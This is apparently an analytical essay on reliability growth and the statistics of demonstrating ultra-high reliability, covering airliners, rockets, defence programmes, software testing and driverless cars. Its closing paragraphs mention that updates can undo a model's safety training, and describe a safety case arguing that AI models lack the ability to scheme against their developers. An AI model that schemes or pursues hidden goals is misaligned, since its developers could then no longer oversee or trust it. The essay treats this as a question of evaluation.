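Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The averages for the third and fourth generations run to 2025. Those for the first and second generations end around 1981 and 2008, when few of these aircraft were still flying. A hull loss is an accident that damages an aircraft beyond economic repair.

| Generation | First service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
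|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | early jets with dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Boeing's figures allow a rough test of the power law. Airlines had made 998 million departures by the end of 2025, about 286 million of them in the last ten years, going by Boeing's regional tables. The fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent between the decade to 2015 and the decade to 2025, while cumulative departures, measured at the middle of each decade, rose by only about 44 per cent. With a growth exponent of 0.4, that rise in departures would have reduced the accident rate by about 14 per cent.

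The actual fall corresponds to an exponent of about 2.5. The counts are small, with 31 fatal accidents in the later decade and about twice as many in the earlier one, but even a generous allowance for chance leaves the exponent above 1.3. Airliners therefore improved much faster in this period than Duane's relation predicts.

One likely reason is that the world fleet contains many designs, and airlines replace old types with better ones. Pilot training and air traffic control also improve over time, even if people don't fly more. If the whole difference between generations were due to the aircraft, replacing the remaining third-generation jets would cut the fatal accident rate from about 0.08 per million flights to 0.04, without fixing any faults in fourth-generation jets. After that, this source of improvement would run out.

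The share of the difference due to the aircraft themselves is less certain. Airbus reports that fatal collisions with terrain by aircraft under control were 87 per cent rarer in the third generation than in the second, and that fatal losses of control were 91 per cent rarer in the fourth than in the third. These are the accidents that terrain warnings and protective flight controls should prevent. But Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

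Boeing's list of hull losses by type suggests a smaller effect. Airbus' original A320 family, which introduced the fourth generation, has lost 0.17 aircraft per million departures. The Boeing 737-600 to -900, which Airbus places in the third generation because it lacks the electronic controls, has lost 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, because its record starts a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Still, much of the gap between the two generations probably comes from older types in the third generation.

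Neither manufacturer's totals include the Air India crash, because its cause is officially undetermined. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts it. Adding it would raise Boeing's ten-year total of fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but the deaths on board from 1,115 to 1,356. Definitions affect single-year counts even more. Boeing lists three fatal accidents in 2025, while AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a count of eight from the airline association IATA, which also covers propeller aircraft.

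### One in a billion of what?

The average flight in 2025 lasted about 2.4 hours. At that length, Boeing's figures for the last decade imply one fatal accident per 22 million flight-hours, and Airbus' rate for fourth-generation aircraft implies one per 59 million. These intervals are far longer than those in any development test in this literature, but still far short of a billion hours.

Most of these accidents didn't start with a broken part. Boeing's regional tables classify 5 of the 31 fatal accidents as failures of a system or component, and 12 as loss of control or trouble on or near the runway. Counting only the 5 gives about one fatal accident per 135 million flight-hours. The categories are rough. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the same software pushed the nose down in response to bad sensor data, but the tables appear to count one as a component failure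 and the other as a loss of control.

The figure of one in a billion comes from certification, where it applies to each potentially catastrophic failure condition rather than to the whole aircraft. Regulators ask manufacturers to show that each such condition is "extremely improbable", which they interpret as less than once in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft with 100 of these conditions could meet the standard and still suffer a catastrophe every 10 million hours on average. The observed rate of catastrophes from all system failures combined is lower than that, so the record is consistent with the standard, but it can't confirm the figure for any one condition.

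### Rockets and the Space Shuttle

Launch vehicles have thinner margins than airliners and have flown a tiny fraction as much. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, tabulates 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999. The systems failed in 28 per cent of their first five launches and in 6.8 per cent of all 3,665 launches. The last column below gives the growth exponent that Duane's relation would need to connect each launcher's two failure rates.

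| Launcher | Failures in first 5 launches | Failures in all launches | Exponent from these two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | 3 | 88 of 1,573 | 0.41 |
| Atlas | 3 | 39 of 297 | 0.37 |
| Delta | 1 | 14 of 271 | 0.34 |
| Kosmos | 1 | 24 of 436 | 0.29 |
| Proton | 1 | 30 of 264 | 0.14 |

These exponents are similar to those from hardware test programmes, but they don't show that reliability followed a power law, because any two points fit one. Five launches are also too few to estimate the starting failure rate well. One more early failure would have raised Delta's exponent from 0.34 to 0.51.

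Benjamin and colleagues examined the intermediate points and described a different shape. Early on, the probability of losing the vehicle fell exponentially, halving roughly every 40 flights. They found a similar pace for Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta and the Shuttle, and attributed it to a common policy of removing each unforeseen cause of failure as soon as it appeared. Progress then slowed. On their later curve for Soyuz and Molniya, halving the risk takes about 770 flights, and the risk is still about 2 per cent at flight 1,500. A fast decline followed by a slow one can easily look like a power law when the data are viewed coarsely.

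The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, which is too few losses to plot. NASA engineers used a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that adds up the estimated probabilities of all the accident sequences analysts can identify. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the final version of the model to earlier flights, using what NASA had learned in 30 years. The estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle was 1 in 12 on the first flight and 1 in 90 by the 133rd, according to the figures Orr quotes.

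Those two estimates also give an exponent of 0.41, but the risk did not follow Duane's curve between them. A power law through both would put the risk at about 1 in 45 by the 25th flight, on which Challenger was destroyed in 1986. A news report reposted on the space history site collectSPACE gives the estimate for that period as 1 in 10. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights and describes the whole history as a series of steps.

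Changes to the shuttle raised its risk as well as lowering it. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, to comply with a federal directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent. Changes after the loss of Columbia in 2003 cut it by about 35 per cent from its level before the accident. Much of the remaining risk came from the basic design, and NASA's *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* described major design improvements as unlikely before the programme ended.

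The retrospective estimates may be too pessimistic, because at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely would have been only 8 per cent. But the lack of early improvement is easy to explain. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam could damage the orbiter. A run of successful flights made both dangers seem smaller than they were. Reliability did not grow with the number of flights because nobody acted in time on what the flights had revealed.

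### Defence programmes that fell short

Many military programmes missed their reliability targets despite having growth curves, handbooks and a test-and-fix routine. According to the National Research Council, which draws on the annual reports of the Pentagon's director of operational testing from 2006 to 2011, a large share of systems, often as much as half, failed to reach their required reliability in operational tests.

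Some systems fell far short of their reliability requirements. A small drone for Army brigades averaged 1.5 hours between aborts, less than a tenth of the requirement, and a brigade would have needed 129 spares to keep its operations going. The F-22 fighter reached acceptable reliability after an extra $700 million in spending.

Nobody can fit a growth curve to this record, because it gives the share of programmes that failed, not the number of failures and hours in each one, but it does bear on what testing can achieve. During the 1990s the Pentagon relaxed its oversight of contractors and lost many of its reliability engineers. In 1998 it cancelled MIL-STD-785B, the standard that had made contractors justify a growth rate. Critics of the standard had objected that it expected about 30 per cent of a system's reliability to come from design and 70 per cent from growth during testing.

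The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, concluded in 2008 that no amount of testing would make up for a badly planned reliability programme. The Pentagon began requiring reliability growth plans again that year. In a 2010 survey, 90 per cent of programmes with recently approved test plans intended to collect and report reliability data. By 2015 the National Research Council still saw no significant rise in the share of systems that met their requirements. Development takes 10 to 15 years, so the reforms may not have had time to work. Programmes may also have drawn growth curves without doing the engineering. And a missed requirement doesn't always mean a bad system, since some requirements are unrealistic.

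### Downer's explanation

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, starts his book *Rational Accidents* from the puzzle that airliners are extremely reliable even though engineers can't prove by testing that a new one will almost never fail. He thinks calculation can't prove it either. Every test differs from real service in countless ways, and someone has to judge which differences matter. Those judgements can be wrong even when they are careful and reasonable. Downer calls the resulting disasters "rational accidents", because even perfect diligence would not have prevented them. Since airliners are so reliable anyway, their makers must know something that formal assessments don't supply.

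Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to experience with designs that barely change. Airliners from different decades have similar shapes, structures and layouts, and manufacturers adopt new materials and systems slowly, so what engineers learn from one type still applies to the next. Thousands of similar aircraft fly every day, investigators examine accidents in great detail, and engineers apply the lessons to later designs. On this view, the official calculations mostly formalize what engineers have already learned from aircraft in service. An industry with few units, varied designs or failures too terrible to learn from can't copy this method, and Downer includes nuclear power in that group.

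Successive versions of the Boeing 737 fit this account fairly well. The rates are from Boeing.

| Version | Entered service | Hull losses | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | 103 | 1.76 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | 68 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | late 1997 | 23 | 0.16 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | 2 | 0.27 |

The 737's loss rate fell elevenfold over three versions of the design, though the environment it operated in also became safer. Both MAX losses involved a system that worked differently from anything on earlier 737s, which suggests that small departures from a familiar design can be dangerous. Two losses are too few to show that the MAX's overall loss rate is really higher.

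Rockets also offer some support for the idea that experience with one design transfers to another. Thor failed in five of its first ten launches. Engineers then built Delta from it, replacing the components that had proved unreliable, and Delta failed once in its first five launches. The FAA's *Appendix K*, part of the rules for long overwater flights, also lets a manufacturer count some experience from another aircraft, provided that a significant portion comes from the candidate aircraft itself.

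The method is expensive. Boeing's record since 1959 includes 645 fatal accidents, in which 30,434 people on board died.

### The case for analysis and design standards

Experience alone can't explain the numbers, however. Suppose the first jets had resembled the system at the start of this section, with one fatal accident every 100 hours after 1,000 hours of flight. At a growth exponent of 0.4, the entire 1.97 billion hours of jet travel would have reduced the rate to one accident every 33,000 hours or so. The actual rate is one every 22 million hours. Either airliners were already reliable when they entered service, or they improved far faster than equipment under test. The first generation's accident rates support the first explanation, and the fleet's recent record supports the second. Even those early jets were lost at a rate of only 4.48 per million flights, while Soyuz and Molniya failed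 in 5.6 per cent of launches over four decades of experience with closely related designs.

Much of that head start comes from design rules. An airliner must be able to continue a take-off after an engine fails, and its structure must carry more than the greatest load expected in service. These protections work from the first flight, even against faults that nobody has discovered yet. A rocket can't be built with such margins, because every extra kilogram of structure reduces its payload.

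The 777 is the best single example in favour of analysis. The FAA created a new route to approval that let it fly far from land without the service experience earlier twin-engine aircraft had needed, so engineers had to make their case from design work and testing. Over its first eleven years of long-range flights, the aircraft had about 0.004 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fifth of the limit for 180-minute flights. The engineers didn't have to wait for the 777 itself to fail, although Downer could reply that they knew what to analyse and test because of earlier engines, which is surely true.

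Analysis has a poor record of predicting failure rates when the design is new and there is little operating experience. In 1982 consultants put the risk of losing a Shuttle crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A later estimate put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. A different analysis in 1983 gave 1 in 35, so the method also mattered. Predictions for nuclear reactors have been more accurate. The first full risk study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that by the end of 2012 the world had seen three such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000. The study's prediction was too low by only a factor of four, but two of the three accidents happened in ways it hadn't modelled.

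Service records can rule out the simplest explanation, that the failure rate falls along Duane's line to one in a billion as hours accumulate. They are much weaker evidence of how much stable designs and good analysis each contributed, because successful airliners have had both. Terrain warnings show how closely the two are connected. Accident investigators identified the problem, and engineers then designed a device that warns crews even about mountains no airliner has hit. A clean test would require a radically new airliner, approved on analysis alone, to fly for hundreds of millions of hours, and manufacturers have good reasons not to build one.

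## How much testing it takes to demonstrate ultra-high reliability

A program with no faults has a failure rate of zero from its first hour of use, but testing can't establish that. If the program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, testers can conclude only that it fails less than once in 334 hours, at the 95 per cent confidence they often require. Airliners became extremely reliable over decades of service, which also provided the evidence of their reliability. Anyone who wants the same assurance about a new system before it enters service needs another source of evidence.

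### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show with confidence C that the rate is below λ, the failure-free run must be so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would complete it with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C)/λ

Demonstrating an MTBF at 95 per cent confidence requires a test about three times as long as the MTBF without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the test would take 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units tested in parallel would need 340 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 × 10^9 hours.

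Large airliners have flown 1.97 billion hours. Even if a type of failure had never happened in that time, the record would be too short to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one per billion hours.

### Why growth models don't shorten the test

The zero-failure rule doesn't use the failures that engineers have already found and fixed, but a growth model does. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined whether this could reduce the testing needed.

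Butler and Finelli took six programs from Nagel's debugging experiments. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs, and the fitted line implied that each bug was about a quarter as frequent as the one before. Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which at ten inputs a second allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^(−15) per input.

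According to the fitted line, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But they can't remove the 23rd bug until it appears, and it would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, which takes 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These are favourable assumptions. Few hardware programmes improve as fast as this pattern of bugs implies, and the calculation also assumes that every fix works and that the line stays straight for another eleven orders of magnitude.

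Faster testing helps only some systems. If a program makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't be sped up much. Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubt then is whether the simulator and the software that judges each answer can be trusted.

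Butler and Finelli also considered systems in which three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each program fails once in a million inputs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 inputs. But the programs may not fail independently, just as engines serviced by the same mechanic may not. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same input far more often than independent programs would.

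Testing may not expose such a dependence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and simultaneous failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of revealing no simultaneous failure. An analyst who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

### What a failure-free run supports

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Their example is a command and control program whose estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total test time rose 11.7-fold. Under Duane's relation, this gives a growth exponent of about 0.53. By the end, total test time was 71 times the estimated mean time to failure, so reaching a mean time to failure of a billion hours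 this way would take far more than a billion hours of testing.

Fixes also make high reliability harder to demonstrate, because a single bad one could make a program much less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a fix can come only from running the program for a long time afterwards without failure.

To find out how much such a run is worth, they used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability distribution describes someone's beliefs about the failure rate, and test results update it. Suppose an observer starts with no reason to favour any value of λ, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The updated distribution for λ is t₀·e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this distribution gives

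P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 99 per cent, but the chance of lasting another million hours is only one in a thousand. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

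An observer with good reasons for confidence can claim more, but most of the claim then rests on those reasons. In one example, a program must have a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer whose estimate just reaches 50 per cent after the test could already have put the chance at 46 per cent before it, so the test would add only four percentage points.

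Because of this problem, the aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit on software errors and instead requires developers to follow prescribed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion either. They prefer designs that can tolerate less reliable software, and cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection than that must get some of it from separate safety systems.

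### The dispute over driverless miles

Death rates on the road are much higher than one in a billion hours, but measuring them still takes a great deal of driving. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

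| What the test must show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for injuries | Miles, for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

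The first row is the zero-failure rule applied to miles. The second needs far more driving because estimating a rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures. The third is the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety through test driving alone and need other kinds of evidence.

They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called such timescales silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His objection holds for the smaller figure, since Waymo's fleet alone now drives 275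 million miles in about 17 months, but at that pace it would still need 55 years to drive 11 billion.

The website Driverless Future objected that the report counts deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. The objection is fair, but correcting the error increases the distance that must be driven without a fatal crash. Using the website's figures for 2015, that distance is 291 million miles.

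*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, raises the more serious objection that regulators need only decide that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human driver. They license teenagers after a short test and take the licence away if their driving record is bad. Developers could likewise release cars after supervised driving and simulation, track them closely and withdraw them if they crash too often. This policy is workable, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Even showing that a car is no more than twice as deadly as human drivers takes 137 million miles without a death.

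Phil Koopman, writing on the same mailing list, also considered the report dated, because every software update and every change in where the cars drive may invalidate earlier experience. He added that the human death rate varies with conditions, so companies can choose a flattering comparison. Peter Ladkin replied that the calculation is still sound, and noted that the report repeats the argument of the two 1993 papers without citing either. Lorenzo Strigini agreed with Koopman that the assumption of an unchanging car is normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage is too low even when all of it is counted, its safety claim certainly fails.

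### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers already know something about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a way to include this knowledge in the analysis without exaggerating it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate, and most of its details would be guesswork. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the few statements that engineers can defend. It considers every prior distribution consistent with those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

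In their main example, engineers are 90 per cent confident before road testing that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The initial confidence is θ, the ambitious goal is ε = 1.09 × 10^(−10) deaths per mile, and the human rate is p = 1.09 × 10^(−8). In the least favourable distribution, the car has probability θ of only just meeting the goal and probability 1 − θ of being very slightly worse than human drivers.

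After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the safe car are

[θ/(1 − θ)]·e^((p − ε)n)

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving therefore has to improve them only by a factor of 2.1, which gives

n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) = 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires, but the two methods mean slightly different things by 95 per cent confidence. In theirs, it means that a car at the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, whereas here it is the probability that this car is safe enough. The table uses the formula above to show how the requirement depends on θ.

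| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

So the saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults.

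Such a track record is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes out of eight. But if driving were the only evidence, confirming that even one earlier car met the goal would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

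The result is also sensitive to a single death, which raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under the same formula and assumptions. The least favourable distribution then assumes that a death would be almost impossible with a safe car, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not safe. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that the method is conservative only about the particular quantity being calculated, so an assumption that is cautious for one purpose may not be cautious for another.

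For ultra-high reliability, this reduction in testing isn't enough. If engineers were already 90 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 billion hours, they would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Testing one unit would take 86,000 years instead of 340,000.

### Evidence from the previous version

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If Waymo changed its software every week, each version would cover about 4 million miles, less than 2 per cent of the 275 million.

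A falling failure rate over many versions doesn't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that safety depends on the version now in use, and the latest update may have made that version less safe. A growth model would keep forecasting improvement until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues would accept its forecast as a source of initial confidence if such forecasts had proved accurate at the very high confidence levels involved, but researchers have rarely checked this.

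Zhao and colleagues extended their method to updates by adding one more quantity, the engineers' confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim above.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
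| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the start, because the calculation assumes a 90 per cent chance of meeting the ambitious goal only for the old version. The new version benefits from that assumption only through its comparison with the old one. If engineers could justify the same 90 per cent for the new version directly, the old version's miles would reduce the driving needed only if they were more than about 95 per cent sure that the new version was no worse than the old one.

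The risk from software updates also accumulates. If each weekly update has a 1 per cent chance of making the car less safe, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one update in a year will do so.

### A new part and a retrained network

For a small hardware change, engineers can often justify high confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose a connector causes 5 per cent of a machine's failures and engineers replace it with a new design. They can test hundreds of the new connectors separately from the machine. Even if the new design failed twice as often, the machine's failure rate would rise by only 5 per cent, as long as the connector didn't affect anything else.

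Littlewood and Strigini describe how a series of such changes, each followed by long service, could in principle justify a claim of ultra-high reliability for a system that began with ordinary reliability. The argument works only if engineers understand how the parts interact. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another that can't bear it. In some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

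This kind of reasoning rarely applies to retraining a network, because nobody can say in advance that the change will affect only 5 per cent of failures. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that updates can cause forgetting and that even well-intended ones can undo a model's safety training.

But the size of a change matters as well as its type. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which discusses robots that revise their own learning procedures, gives the example of a new gripper, which can invalidate behaviour the robot learned with the old one. Restoring the earlier software won't help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sorts changes by their consequences. Minor ones may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or the hazards it meets may require re-evaluating the whole system.

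### Arguments for keeping earlier evidence

If a simple, separate system can stop the car safely whatever the network does, the evidence about that system may still apply after the network is retrained, because the safety system itself hasn't changed. But Zhao and colleagues warn that a retrained network makes different mistakes, so the safety system may face emergencies that it handles less well.

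Developers can also argue that a new version is safe by comparing it directly with the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this comparison for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers run regression tests on the new version to look for a loss of safety. However, the zero-failure rule applies to these tests too. If the new version passes 10,000 cases drawn at random from ordinary use, developers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than one case in about 3,300. Regression tests are good at catching large losses of safety, but they can't show that a very low failure rate has stayed low.

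A mathematical guarantee could make sampling unnecessary. *Provably Safe Model Updates* describes a way to certify a region of parameter values in which a network keeps a specified safety property. An update that stays inside the region needs no new test for that property. This method is the closest counterpart to changing one part of a machine and leaving the rest alone. But it covers only properties that have been stated formally, and "never hits a pedestrian" is much harder to state formally than a correct answer on a fixed set of inputs.

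When neither a guarantee nor a complete retest is practical, engineers can give the old evidence less weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that existing practice usually keeps all of it or none. The paper presents a version of conservative Bayesian inference that gives partial weight to a car's earlier record when the car moves to new operating conditions. With a weight of one half, 200 million earlier miles would count as 100 million. Engineers still have to justify the weight, which they can't derive from the miles alone.

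All these arguments depend on knowing which evidence a change affects. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes recording which component versions each safety check covered, and marking the check as out of date when one of those components changes. Current practice can be much looser. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against their developers' wishes. It extended the argument to "immediate successors" that followed within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises this limit because no measurable criterion supports it, and a successor could be much more capable after three months or hardly different after five.
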